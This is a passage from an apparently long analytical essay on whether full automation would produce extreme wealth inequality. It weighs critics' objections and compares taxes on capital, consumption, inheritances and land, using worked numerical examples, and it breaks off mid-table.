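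Kulveit replied in his comment that disruption would mostly hurt other people, and that a state that ran on machines would have little to fear from it. He added that if the threat of disruption did work, the state would come to see a large, free population as a danger and would want a smaller one that was easier to control. He also expects governments to detect dissent before it spreads, though he does not rule out violence in the short term.

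These replies seriously weaken the idea that disruption could protect democracy permanently. They do less to weaken the idea of deliberately maintaining democracy, which people could do in other ways, such as by passing laws that require human approval before the state uses force. But the comparison with exercise overlooks that whoever controlled the robots might gain a great deal by weakening voters, whereas hardly anyone gains by keeping other people unfit. The safeguards would therefore need to be in place before the state stopped depending on people. Trammell and Patel warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default.

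If voters lost control, the predicted extreme inequality would become more likely. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if people keep real democratic control, but if a small group takes over, he expects it to share some wealth and let inequality approach its maximum. Losing democracy would mainly defeat Trammell and Patel's remedy, because a progressive tax on capital requires a government that wants to impose it.

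Redistribution could even make people less secure, because those who can no longer rely on the economy come to rely on the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Taxpayers have some influence over a government that needs their money, but a government that pays every citizen $50,000 a year can threaten to stop paying. Trammell and Patel partly avoid this problem by proposing to redistribute capital itself, which would give people their own income, but this would protect them only as long as the state respected their ownership.

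Kulveit adds that people might keep their capital and their votes and still lose control, because AIs could shape what they want. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, he compares people to a five-year-old whose parents can often change what the child wants just by explaining consequences or offering new experiences. Owners and voters who relied on much more capable AIs to understand the world might be as easy to influence. This is the most speculative of his objections, but it bears directly on Mowshowitz's condition that people stay in control of their own decisions.

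### Whether the argument is a forecast

Trammell and Patel's general defense against all of this is that they set out to explore one model of inequality, and a useful model has to hold many things fixed. Kulveit agrees that narrow models can be useful if their makers state clearly where they apply. The alternative is to consider everything that could reverse the result, including governance and military technology. He objects to presenting narrow work as broad, and in a footnote he names "Capital in the 22nd Century" as an example of the kind of economics he is criticizing.

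He has a point about the presentation, which includes forecasts. The subtitle says that Piketty is "probably right about the future", and Patel told readers that full automation "will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality". Trammell and Patel also advise readers on how to secure a share of the future for their heirs, which is useful only if the heirs could keep that share.

But Kulveit's own arithmetic is too pessimistic. He imagines an analysis that relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and concludes that it would hold in only 0.6 percent of possible worlds. He treats the assumptions as independent, as Krier did earlier. Mowshowitz's four conditions are closely connected, because AIs that reliably served people would make all of them more likely. If the chance of such AIs were 50 percent, and they made every condition nearly certain, all four would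 hold about half the time, whereas multiplying four separate chances of 50 percent gives only 6 percent.

Mowshowitz also asks whether the distribution of wealth among people is the right question if AIs might take everything or leave nobody alive. Survival is more urgent, which is a reason to work on it first, but that doesn't show that Trammell and Patel's answer to their own question is wrong.

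A reader of Kulveit's essay asked which economic conclusions fail once AIs can be consumers or influence what people want. The reader thought that predictions of explosive growth and a shrinking labor share would still hold, which seems right, at least for the supply side of Trammell and Patel's argument. Their prediction about who will own the capital is much more vulnerable, because they consider only people, families and human-founded trusts as possible owners.

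## Whether extreme inequality matters when everyone is rich

Suppose people do keep their capital, and a few families end up owning almost all of it while everyone else lives in great comfort. Trammell and Patel are more cautious about calling this bad than their critics suggest. They recommend heavy taxes "if one wants to limit inequality", and in their last paragraph they leave open whether capital should ideally be distributed equally. Patel took a firmer position in the debate that followed, and several critics told him they didn't see the harm.

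Part of the disagreement arises because people use "inequality" for differences in wealth, consumption and power. Suppose Anna owns $1 trillion of robot factories and spends $1 million a year on herself, while Ben owns nothing and receives $1 million a year from the government. They consume the same amount, but Anna has far more power, because she can buy a newspaper, pay for an election campaign or decide what her factories build.

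Trammell and Patel write that a tax on consumption could equalize what people have left to spend, but that only redistributing capital itself would stop wealth from becoming extremely unequal. They draw this distinction between wealth and consumption in a note that thanks the economist Tom Holden for pressing them on it.

### The case for not minding

Mowshowitz thinks that how much people can consume in absolute terms matters most, though he grants that many people also care how much others have. He sees no inherent problem in one person owning the Andromeda galaxy while someone else has only a comfortable home and a million dollars. He would gladly let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and neither he nor his loved ones aged or died.

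According to Mowshowitz, Holden thinks that only inequality of consumption matters. On this view, Anna's trillion dollars would be harmless as long as she kept reinvesting it, because her factories would produce things for other people.

But it is hard to tell consumption from investment when someone is that rich. Mowshowitz points out that much of what the rich call investment is a way of enjoying their money. If Anna spends $10 billion a year on a settlement on Mars because she likes running it, her accountant will record the spending as an investment, and a comparison of her consumption with Ben's will leave it out.

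Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots "if every material desire is already met". He reasons that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything. This assumes that everyone will have access to what AI can produce. But a robot that can build any house will build one only for its owner or someone who can pay its owner. People with neither capital nor wages would need some other source of income.

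The blogger Scott Alexander suggests that private generosity could provide for people who own little. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he mocks the fear, common among well-off people in Silicon Valley, that they have only a few years left to get rich before they join a "permanent underclass". He thinks a future in which a few oligarchs own everything is a narrow possibility between human extinction and plenty for all. Even then, he says, the worst case is owning a moon, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give a tenth of his wealth to people who have less. Alexander is partly joking, but in his scenario everyone else's comfort depends on Amodei keeping that pledge.

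One reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that even a galaxy contains a limited amount of energy. If twenty people owned 99 percent of the energy humanity could ever reach and refused to share it, everyone else could live only a hundredth as long as they could with all of it. That might mean 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. Few people would find this loss urgent, but it would be real, even for people who had everything they wanted while they lived.

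### What studies of well-being have found

Inequality might also make people unhappy even if it did them no other harm. Thompson believes that happiness depends on how people compare with others, not on how much they have. He took his first flight at about ten, and it gave him some status in small-town Wisconsin because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets. He thinks this kind of envy is what worries Trammell and Patel. He counts it as an advantage that other galaxies are so far away, because nobody would have to see how the owners of those galaxies live.

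In a meta-analysis published in *Nature* in November 2025, Nicolas Sommet and four colleagues combined the results of many studies to test whether people report lower well-being when the society around them is more unequal. Conversable Economist's *Economic Inequality Does Not Cause Lower Subjective Ratings of Well-Being* (2026) explains that this is a separate question from whether poor people report lower well-being than rich people, which they generally do.

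Sommet and his colleagues screened thousands of papers and included 168 studies with more than 11 million participants. Earlier meta-analyses had covered between 9 and 24 studies. On average, people in more unequal places were no less happy or satisfied with their lives. The effect was not statistically significant and was "practically equivalent to zero", whatever the quality or design of the studies. They also ran the analysis on a Gallup survey of more than two million people in over 150 countries.

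Earlier research had found that inequality had small harmful effects on mental health. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health*, a review from 2021, describes a meta-analysis of nine studies with an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If two groups differed by that much, a random person from the group with poorer mental health would score worse than a random person from the other about 52 percent of the time, instead of 50. Another meta-analysis it describes, of 12 studies, found that the risk of depression was 19 percent higher in more unequal populations. Sommet and his colleagues found a similar pattern at first, but it arose because journals had published too many small, unreliable studies with large effects. After they corrected for this, the average effect on mental health was also about zero.

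Sommet and Elliot (2022), in *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*, had already found the same result for the United States. They compared income inequality in counties with how happy and healthy more than 13,000 residents said they were, and used surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly.

Some results in the *Nature* study differed from the averages. Inequality was associated with lower well-being where inflation was high and with higher well-being where it was low. It was also associated with poorer mental health in studies whose participants had lower incomes. Sommet and his colleagues conclude that inequality makes other problems worse but is not a root cause of unhappiness. This conclusion supports Mowshowitz, who cites the study, because he imagines a future in which nobody is poor.

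The studies are weaker evidence against Thompson's view of envy, because they compare people in more and less equal places. Thompson is talking about envy of strangers on a screen, whom people can see equally well in equal and unequal countries. The studies also cover only today's inequality, which is far below the Gini coefficient of 0.95 or more that Trammell and Patel discuss.

The study can't settle the worry about power, because it measures how people feel. Ben might be satisfied with his $1 million a year while having no say in whether the payments continue. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post called individual well-being "the wrong outcome variable" and asked instead whether very unequal societies stay stable enough to protect property and democracy. Happiness surveys would not reveal such a danger until it had begun to affect people's lives.

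### Whether anyone could justify the gaps

Patel said readers had misunderstood him, and that the inequality itself was the problem. As Mowshowitz paraphrases him, early investment choices would fix how rich each family was, and such large gaps would be "hard to justify". On this view, it would be wrong for the heirs of Larry Page, a founder of Google, to own galaxies, even if everyone else could have $10 million a year.

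Trammell and Patel think full automation would invalidate the two usual defenses of high incomes, which are that someone earned them and that society needs to reward hard work and enterprise. Income would have almost nothing to do with merit, and machines would do the work however much their owners received.

Suppose one person puts $10,000 into shares in 2026 and another spends $10,000 on medical bills. If the shares return 20 percent a year after inflation and the family reinvests everything, the first person's grandchildren will have about $91 million after fifty years. The second person's grandchildren will have nothing from that $10,000 and will no longer be able to work their way up, though none of the grandchildren did anything to deserve the difference.

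This argument has limits. Owners would still need a reason to save, and Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would slow growth. Someone who thinks people may keep or give away whatever they acquired fairly doesn't need to show that heirs deserve their inheritance. Mowshowitz also rejects the idea that all human minds have a right to roughly equal wealth while more capable AI minds have no such right. But Patel can object to one family owning a galaxy without defending equal shares.

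Patel gives a good reason to doubt that the owners would be entitled to keep all their wealth, but he doesn't identify anyone it would harm. Mowshowitz can therefore dismiss the point about justification and still take the one about power seriously.

### Wealth as influence over other people

In his essay for Forethought, Trammell says that people who worry about a falling labor share are mainly concerned about its consequences, and he lists "the concentration of influence over the future" first. He and Patel had made a similar point when they discussed the two firms that grow most of America's carrots, arguing that owning most of the capital might give someone an army, whereas owning most of the carrots does not.

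Making everyone richer doesn't solve this problem, because influence depends on how much people have relative to others. Suppose a thousand townspeople can each spend $10 on a local election and one resident can spend $90,000, which is 90 percent of the total. If everyone becomes a thousand times richer, the townspeople can afford far better lives, but that resident's share of the campaign money is still 90 percent.

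In June, Trammell told Patel that some people may accumulate wealth to gain political, philosophical or religious influence. They could get into "an arms race over what society looks like and what people believe". Anyone who wanted a say would have to keep up, so no amount of wealth would ever be enough.

Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, thinks the rational fear about inequality is that the rich will turn their money into political power. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says they might do this by tilting elections, paying bribes for pardons and buying news media. Graham says he used to tell people that technology billionaires didn't do these things, but that all three have now happened under the current American administration. He adds that such behavior is still rare, and that most of these billionaires just want to refine their gadgets.

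Even a few exceptions could matter, though, if each of them owned a large part of the economy.

Wealth doesn't always bring power. Imas compared AI with electricity, whose users got most of the benefits, and added that New York's electricity company, Con Edison, has no great political influence even though everyone depends on it. This is less reassuring in Trammell and Patel's future, where owners receive nearly all income and could use it for whatever they wanted.

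Mowshowitz calls the point about power "the good counter argument". He thinks people are often right to be wary of inequality because it leads to power, and he accepts people owning galaxies only if the political order is stable. He and Patel therefore disagree less than their exchange suggests. Patel would object even if a few people could own nearly everything without gaining control over everyone else, while Mowshowitz would accept that. Both would see a problem if such ownership did bring control, which is the more likely case given the earlier doubts about whether voters would keep control of the state.

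Concern about power also explains why Trammell and Patel want many people to own capital. If the aim were only to share consumption equally, they write, the state might as well own all the capital and divide the output. That would also remove inequality in private wealth, but whoever controlled the state would control the whole economy.

### Preventing poverty and limiting inequality

People who don't mind extreme inequality still have to explain how those without capital or wages would live. The investor Garry Tan answered Patel by praising open markets over redistribution. Mowshowitz calls this a terrible response, because falling prices don't help someone who has no income. He agrees with the AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic that such people would die without charity from the government or private donors.

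The charity would be cheap in a very rich economy. The world now produces about $110 trillion a year, and paying each of its roughly eight billion people $50,000 a year would cost $400 trillion, more than three times as much. The table shows the flat income tax rate that would fund these payments in a larger economy where a tenth of people own all the capital in equal shares and nobody else has any income. It assumes that prices stay the same and that the tax doesn't shrink the economy.

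| Size of the world economy | Tax needed to pay everyone $50,000 a year | Gini coefficient after tax and payments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 36 percent | 0.57 |
| 100 times today's | 3.6 percent | 0.87 |
| 1,000 times today's | 0.36 percent | 0.897 |

Before the tax, the Gini coefficient is 0.9. In the largest economy, a tax of about a third of one percent ends poverty but leaves inequality almost unchanged. Lowering the Gini coefficient to America's present 0.42 would take a 53 percent tax in an economy of any size. So Mowshowitz and Trammell and Patel are both right, he that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable and they that limiting inequality would take a heavy one.

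The small tax is enough only after the economy has grown enormously. Patel raised the possibility of what the researcher Molly Kinder calls a "messy middle", in which AI replaces many workers before it creates enough wealth to compensate them. If AI does a $100,000 job for $99,000, society gains only $1,000. If AI does it for $10,000, society gains $90,000, enough to pay the worker most of the lost salary. Trammell thinks the first case is possible but unlikely to be widespread, because technology that could automate so many jobs would probably also make the economy grow very fast.

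Voters or owners would also have to be willing to pay. Mowshowitz agrees with the economist Paul Novosad that support for a generous welfare state seems to be falling. He hopes this is because people feel they don't have enough themselves. If so, abundance might make them more generous, though he expects the effect to be limited.

Even someone who cares only about poverty has a reason to care about power, because a government could stop the payments people live on. Imas shares this worry with Kulveit and colleagues, so he sees an advantage in giving people capital instead. But it is hard to choose which capital to give them, since today's leading AI company could become worthless and an unknown robotics firm could take over its business.

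## Taxing capital, consumption, inheritances and land

When Patel shared the essay, he said that he and Trammell saw no "obvious solution" to the inequality they predict. The closest they come to one is Piketty's proposal of a high, progressive tax on capital, or at least on the income from it. The two versions are more alike than they seem, because if a fortune earns 15 percent a year, a 3 percent tax on the fortune takes the same amount as a 20 percent tax on its income.

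Trammell and Patel think full automation would make redistribution easier in some ways, as long as democracy lasts, partly because society would no longer need to reward hard work. People also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages, so a state might equalize it without weakening respect for people's other rights.

Mowshowitz doubts that taxes would affect production so little. Robots might work just as hard under a heavy tax, but a person or AI would still decide what they worked on, and the tax would change which projects were worth choosing.

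### The cost in growth

Trammell and Patel concede that their tax would discourage saving, and that this would do much more damage than it does today. Growth in the richest countries now comes from better technology, so a tax that reduces saving leaves the economy somewhat smaller but doesn't permanently slow its growth. In an AK economy, where output is proportional to capital, growth comes from saving, so the tax would slow growth for as long as it lasts.

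Suppose capital produces 20 percent of its value each year and 5 percent of it wears out, so its net return is 15 percent. People discount the future by 3 percent a year, and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they consume. In the standard theory of saving, the economy then grows at the after-tax return minus the discount rate:

growth = (1 − tax rate) × 15 percent − 3 percent

Without a tax, growth is 12 percent a year. A 25 percent tax on the net return cuts it to 8.25 percent. If growth compounds continuously, after 50 years the untaxed economy is about 403 times its original size and the taxed economy is about 62 times, which makes it less than a sixth as large as the untaxed one.

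The difference in living standards is smaller, because people in the taxed economy consume more of what they produce. Their consumption starts at 6.75 percent of the capital stock, compared with 3 percent in the untaxed economy. Consumption in the untaxed economy catches up after about 22 years, and after 50 years it is 2.9 times as high. The tax therefore shifts consumption from the future to the present, which Trammell and Patel call especially unfortunate if people already save too little for future generations.

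Trammell and Patel mention two partial offsets to the growth lost by taxing capital. Taxing capital more than labor encourages people today to overinvest in education, but that distortion would no longer matter in the future they describe. A government could also subsidize saving by the poor. They expect the lost growth to outweigh both offsets, but would still accept it to limit inequality.

### A flat tax on consumption

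In a reply that Albrecht mentions, the economist Basil Halperin noted that when wages disappear, a government could still tax consumption, or something in fixed supply such as land, instead of capital. Holden prefers to tax consumption. In a remark quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), he argues that capital taxes become less desirable as labor's share falls, because they start to reduce the economy's growth rate rather than only its size.

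A flat consumption tax avoids this problem because it takes the same fraction of someone's spending whenever they spend. Suppose Carla has $200, every purchase carries a 100 percent tax, and investments return 10 percent a year. She can buy $100 worth of goods now, or invest the money and buy $110 worth next year, which is still 10 percent more. With a 25 percent tax on capital income instead, waiting would bring her only 7.5 percent more, so she would have less reason to save.

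Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove a general version of this result. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a constant tax on wages combined with a single levy on the capital people already own. A 100 percent consumption tax corresponds to taking half of both. Nobody can avoid a levy on existing capital by saving less in future, so it doesn't discourage saving. In their model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a consumption tax in a way that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. (The normal return is the return investors need before they will invest at all.)

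Their argument also explains why governments would have to tax more than wages. If hours worked rise by half a percent for each 1 percent rise in take-home pay, their formula implies that a wage tax could raise at most about 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent. When labor's share is 10 percent, the tax could raise less than 10 percent of output.

The table compares the two taxes in the earlier AK economy, which starts with an average of $100 of capital per person. Wages are zero, everyone is equally patient, and the government pays everyone an equal share of the revenue. Each tax initially raises $3.75 per person.

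| | No tax | 25 percent tax on capital income | 125 percent tax on consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 12 percent | 8.25 percent | 12 percent |
| Average capital after 50 years | $40,300 | $6,190 | $40,300 |
| Consumption by someone without capital, at first | $0 | $3.75 | $1.67 |
| Consumption by someone without capital, after 50 years | $0 | $232 | $672 |

People without capital do better under the capital tax for about 22 years, and better under the consumption tax after that. Holden's objection is therefore strong for anyone who cares mainly about how much the poor can consume in the long run.

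Trammell and Patel accepted much of it. They wrote in a note added on 3 January that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone introduces no inefficiency in an AK economy. But the tax doesn't spread ownership. In the ten-person economy where one person owns everything, a 900 percent consumption tax would lower the Gini coefficient for consumption from 0.9 to 0.09, but that person would still own everything.

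If large fortunes also earn higher returns, ownership becomes still more concentrated under the flat tax, until a few people own all the capital. Trammell and Patel conclude that anyone who dislikes concentrated wealth for political reasons needs a tax code that takes a larger share of larger fortunes, counting all the tax their owners will ever pay.

They had claimed in another note that taxing consumption would slow growth about as much as redistributing capital. That claim is wrong for a flat tax, as their later note implies. It can be true for a progressive tax, because someone who saves now and spends more later may move into a higher bracket. They also warn that if people don't trust the government to keep the tax constant, the rich may shift their spending to years when the rate is low.

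A flat tax on capital income wouldn't spread ownership in the example either. It slows the growth of every fortune by the same amount, and people who expect their payments to keep growing spend them instead of buying capital. To spread ownership, the tax has to be progressive. Suppose a rich group owns 90 percent of all capital and only its members pay the 25 percent tax. Their fortunes then grow 3.75 percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's, and their share falls to half of all capital after about 59 years.

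### Owners who hardly spend anything

A consumption tax collects little from someone who keeps reinvesting. Anna, who owns $1 trillion of robot factories and spends $1 million a year on herself, would pay $1 million a year under a 100 percent consumption tax. A 25 percent tax on capital income would take $37.5 billion a year if her factories earned a net return of 15 percent. The usual answer is that Anna or her heirs will spend the money eventually and pay the tax then. But Trammell and Patel predict that the people who end up owning nearly everything will be those who put off spending longest.

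Korinek and Lockwood reach a similar conclusion about a later stage of automation. They imagine that AI systems, or a few people who already consume all they want, own the capital and reinvest nearly everything. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax capital directly, including its normal return. They compare this to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree.

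In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest version, the government should take a share of the AI's resources each year equal to the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. The tax applies to everything the AI has left after its own spending, including that year's growth. If those resources would otherwise grow 20 percent a year, the tax takes 4.8 percent of the starting amount, or about a quarter of the growth. If people are less willing to accept low consumption now for high consumption later, the calculated rate is about 11 percent, which takes more than 60 percent of the growth.

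This model gives no weight to the AI's own interests and assumes that the government can make the AI pay. It still supports Trammell and Patel's point that the case for taxing consumption instead of capital depends on owners eventually consuming what they own.

Mowshowitz adds that AIs don't consume in the usual sense, so a government that taxed only consumption would tax people but not AIs. He thinks this would speed up people's loss of control.

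Consumption is also hard to measure and tax when people produce things for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. The problem could be much larger after full automation, because someone whose own robots built her house and grew her food would buy very little. When such limits keep the consumption tax below its ideal level, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital income is worthwhile too, even while people still do most of the consumption. A small tax on capital income reduces inequality noticeably and hardly distorts saving.

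### Cowen's list of things to tax

In his Marginal Revolution reply, Cowen suggests taxing things that are hard to move or that mainly the rich buy. He expects good homes in good locations to become extremely valuable and would tax them more. He would also raise taxes on goods such as paintings and yachts. He suggests taxing health care more too, because he expects people to live longer and spend far more on it. Some patients would fly abroad for knee surgery, but most care would stay local. If balancing the budget meant that people died at 95 instead of 97, Cowen thinks the shorter lives might even have some social benefits.

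Taxing different goods at different rates might make sense in an automated economy. Economists usually favor taxing most goods equally and redistributing through income tax, but Korinek and Lockwood argue that the case for this weakens as wages disappear. When consumption taxes are high, it matters more whether people can make a good at home or hide it from the tax, which is difficult with a house in a desirable neighborhood.

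These taxes could fund public services, but they would do little to limit the concentration of wealth. Anna could live in the most expensive house in the world and still reinvest almost all her income. The health care tax would burden people with modest incomes, unless the government gave them something in return. Mowshowitz objects that Cowen is describing today's economy "in a trenchcoat". The objection is fair if the subject is full automation, but Cowen says he doesn't expect capital to become anything close to a perfect substitute for labor soon.

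Cowen also argues that most of the returns will almost certainly not stay with the owners of capital. He imagines someone called Simon Legree whose AI can produce all the world's output from a single watt of energy. If Legree hoards the output, he makes no profit, so its price must fall until other people can buy it.

Mowshowitz's answer to Tan applies here too, since falling prices don't help people who have no income. Legree could also use his machines to build more machines, or trade with other owners.

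### Paying people in money or in shares

In June, Trammell told Patel that it is worth separating how a government raises money from how it distributes the money. A government could tax consumption, buy shares on the open market and give them to everyone. He thought this would probably be better than seizing part of one company that happened to be well known. Giving out shares would also spread ownership, and a flat consumption tax doesn't discourage saving.

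But people could sell their shares. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey proposals for "universal basic capital", in which everyone receives a right to part of the income from capital. They argue that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate these rights, or the scheme would stop reducing inequality. This restriction would protect the payments but give people less control over these rights than over ordinary property.

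Unlike a fixed cash payment, income from capital grows with the economy. If the government pays everyone a fixed $50,000 a year and the economy grows 8.25 percent a year, after 50 years the payment will have shrunk to less than a sixtieth of its original size relative to the economy. The government could tie the payment to capital income, but Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases.

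Growiec and colleagues conclude that universal basic capital, or a basic income funded by capital taxes, is most likely to reduce inequality permanently. Korinek and Lockwood, who take into account how much a capital tax would reduce saving, prefer a consumption tax. Growiec and colleagues show how a capital tax changes the distribution of income, but their framework doesn't measure its effect on saving because it deliberately leaves people's preferences unspecified.

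Several other proposals target AI specifically, including a "token tax" on the use of AI models, which process text in small pieces called tokens. Growiec and colleagues think this tax could reduce inequality for a while, but would eventually collect almost nothing relative to the size of the economy. Software is easy to copy, so they expect most income to go to the owners of scarce chips and robots. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers use them, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage production.

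Taxing AI may also make sense before full automation. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) compares taxes on AI and on traditional capital and finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office and other cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

Patel worried that a capital tax might start small and keep rising, as the income tax did, and that investors, expecting this, would invest less. This is a serious problem for any tax on capital, because people decide whether to invest based on future rates as well as the present one. Surprise increases in a consumption tax would cause similar fears because, as Korinek and Lockwood point out, they take part of the wealth people have already saved.

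### Whether workers would pay the capital tax

Albrecht objects that a tax on capital would lower wages and so hurt the people it was supposed to help. Economists use the term "tax incidence" for who a tax makes poorer, which may not be the person who pays it.

Suppose savers will consume their money instead of investing it if they earn less than 4 percent after tax. When capital income is taxed at 20 percent, they invest less, capital becomes scarcer, and its return before tax rises to 5 percent. In the long run, savers still earn 4 percent after tax. Firms pay more for capital, and under competition they can afford it only by paying workers less.

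The size of the wage cut follows from the shares of income. In a competitive economy, what firms pay for capital and labor adds up to the price of what they sell. If the cost of capital rises by a small percentage and the price of output stays the same, wages must fall enough to cancel the increase:

labor share × percentage fall in wages = capital share × percentage rise in the return before tax

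Dividing by labor's share gives

percentage fall in wages = (capital share ÷ labor share) × percentage rise in the return before tax

A 1 percent rise in the return on capital cuts wages by about 0.67 percent when capital's share is 40 percent, and by 4 percent when it is 80 percent. At 99 percent, a rise of only 0.1 percent would cut wages by about 10 percent. When capital and labor are easy to substitute, firms also get rid of more machines as machines become more expensive. Albrecht therefore argues that the conditions that make capital accumulate explosively also make it a bad thing to tax. An agreement between all countries wouldn't solve this, because people could still avoid the tax by saving less.

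Albrecht's conclusion follows from his assumptions, but it leaves out what the government does with the revenue. Suppose output is 100, labor's share is 60 percent, the elasticity of substitution is one, and the government taxes capital income at 10 percent and gives the revenue to workers. Before the capital stock shrinks, the tax raises 4 and workers have 64. In the long run, the capital stock falls by 16 percent and output falls to 93.2. Wages drop from 60 to 55.9, but workers also receive 3.7 from the tax, for a total of 59.7, very slightly less than they had before the tax. Mowshowitz also found Albrecht's conclusion puzzling, since redistribution can plainly reduce inequality even if it lowers output.

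Albrecht's argument is strongest in his Scenario B, the transition in which capital's share becomes very high but accumulation eventually stops. If the elasticity stays at one and capital's share is 95 percent, the same 10 percent tax would eventually shrink output by 86 percent. Wages and payments together would fall to about 2, compared with wages of 5 before the tax. The decline would take centuries because such an economy adjusts very slowly. Workers would at first have far more than before, since the tax initially brings in 9.5, but their distant descendants would have less.

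The argument changes in Scenario C, where capital grows without limit. The formula requires the pre-tax return to rise when people save less, but in an AK economy technology fixes that return. In the earlier example, the pre-tax return stays at 15 percent when the tax is introduced, and savers receive 11.25 percent, still far more than the 3 percent they need to keep accumulating. They save less and the economy grows more slowly, but nothing forces firms to cut wages.

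The tax could still slow wage growth. Suppose labor earns 1 percent of output, the elasticity of substitution is 2, and output starts at 100. Wages then grow about half as fast as output. Over 50 years, they rise from 1 to about 20 without the tax, but only to about 8 with the 25 percent tax. But if workers make up nine-tenths of the population and everyone receives an equal payment, workers' payments after 50 years come to about 1,040, which makes their combined income from wages and payments about fifty times what they would earn without the tax.

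Albrecht's claim that capital taxation fails in Scenario C is therefore wrong if the government pays out the revenue. The drawback is slower growth, as Trammell and Patel said. His warning is more useful for the decades before full automation, when most people still depend on wages. It would also hold if the government spent the revenue on something of no use to workers.

A tax on profits wouldn't necessarily slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that neither a proportional tax on profits nor a basic income changes firms' decisions about automation. If automating brings a firm $10 million in profit and keeping its workers brings $8 million, a 25 percent tax reduces these to $7.5 million and $6 million, and the firm still automates. A tax on each robot could change its decision. This result takes the supply of savings as given, so it doesn't contradict Albrecht, whose concern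 is how much people save.

### Inheritances

Trammell and Patel think a particularly promising approach is to tax large inheritances and subsidize small ones, perhaps by giving every newborn some capital. They think taxing inheritances would do less to discourage saving than taxing people while they are alive.

People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will consume themselves. Trammell and Patel cite a 2007 paper by Kopczuk and Lupton, who estimate that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived as long as they planned for. Someone who dies with $10 million might have kept $5 million in case they lived to 100. They needed that $5 million for their own old age, so an inheritance tax on it would hardly have changed how much they saved.

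This evidence comes from ordinary people saving for retirement. The future owners in Trammell and Patel's account instead want their heirs, or the causes they support, to own as much as possible, so they might react strongly to an inheritance tax. They could also put their wealth into trusts that never expire, so the law would have to tax trusts at regular intervals.

An inheritance tax would collect little if the very rich stopped dying, as Mowshowitz expects, and even very long lives would weaken it. If a family's fortune grows four percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, a 70 percent tax cancels the advantage when the fortune changes hands every 30 years, but the rate has to be about 98 percent when it changes hands every 100 years.

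Such a rate would give the owner an enormous incentive to avoid the tax. Mowshowitz accepts that taxing people at death has some advantages over taxing them every year, but he thinks an inheritance tax large enough to matter would distort people's choices far more than a wealth tax would. A smaller tax could still fund a payment to every newborn, which would help people who inherit nothing even if the largest fortunes kept growing.

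### Land and natural resources

A tax on land avoids the main problems of a tax on machines. The amount of land doesn't shrink when the government taxes it, and a landlord can't move it abroad. Trammell and Patel therefore favor taxing land and other natural resources more heavily than capital that people can accumulate.

But such a tax can't raise more than the resources earn. If a farmer will pay at most $100 a year to rent an acre, a tax of $100 a year takes all the owner's income from it and reduces its price to zero. At $110, nobody would want to own it. Natural resources currently earn no more than about 5 percent of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel see little sign that this share is rising.

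In the ten-person economy with one owner, collecting that entire 5 percent and sharing it equally would lower the Gini coefficient for income only from 0.9 to 0.855. But in a world economy 100 times its present size, the same revenue would more than pay for the $50,000 a year per person discussed earlier. Mowshowitz likewise thinks a resource tax would raise revenue efficiently but wouldn't solve inequality, and he still wants governments to adopt one.

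The 5 percent figure leaves out urban land, which is valuable mostly because it is close to other people. Governments could collect more than 5 percent of national income if they taxed urban land too, since it would be hard for everyone in a city to move away together. Trammell and Patel expect this extra revenue to disappear if capital becomes perfectly mobile, because factories and offices would no longer need to be in any particular place.

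It is also hard to tell how much of a property's value comes from nature. Farmland usually sells together with its irrigation system, and a tax on both would discourage people from building irrigation. Korinek and Lockwood think separating the two will become more worthwhile as capital's share rises. They also list radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and some unique collections of data among the things a government might tax in this way. But people may have found a deposit that looks fixed today only because they hoped to profit from it.

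The same reasoning applies to monopoly profits. If a leading AI company would still build its models while earning half as much, the government could tax the other half without reducing investment. Korinek and Lockwood think such profits could be large in an economy dominated by AI. But it is hard to know in advance how much profit a company needs to make its investment worthwhile. A company that risks $10 billion on a one in ten chance of success needs to make more than $100 billion when it succeeds, and a government that sees only the winner could easily mistake this for excess profit.

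Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to come from natural resources once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. A tax on those resources could then cover almost the whole economy without slowing growth. They think this may be a long way off, and that a few families could already own most of the land by then.

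## Capital flight, international agreement and other measures

Trammell and Patel expect capital to be hard to tax even if democracy survives because, unlike land, it can move abroad. If a country taxes robot factories, an owner can build the next one elsewhere. People care much more about where they live than about where their machines are, so a higher tax on capital drives away investment much faster than a higher tax on wages drives away workers. They think this is probably the main reason governments already tax income from capital more lightly than wages.

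### Why automation would make capital more mobile

Owners seldom move a working factory. They stop replacing its machines and put new money elsewhere, which takes much less time when returns are high. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, say $100 million in each, and reinvests everything she earns. One country then raises its tax on capital, and she sends all new investment to the other. She has twice as much there once her total has grown from $200 million to $300 million. If growth compounds continuously,

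years needed = ln(1.5) ÷ return = 0.405 ÷ return

which is about 8 years at a 5 percent return and about 5 months at 100 percent.

She can also replace equipment in the other country as it wears out or becomes obsolete. If the return is measured after depreciation, the formula becomes 0.405 ÷ (return + depreciation).

| Return | No depreciation | 10 percent depreciation | 30 percent depreciation |
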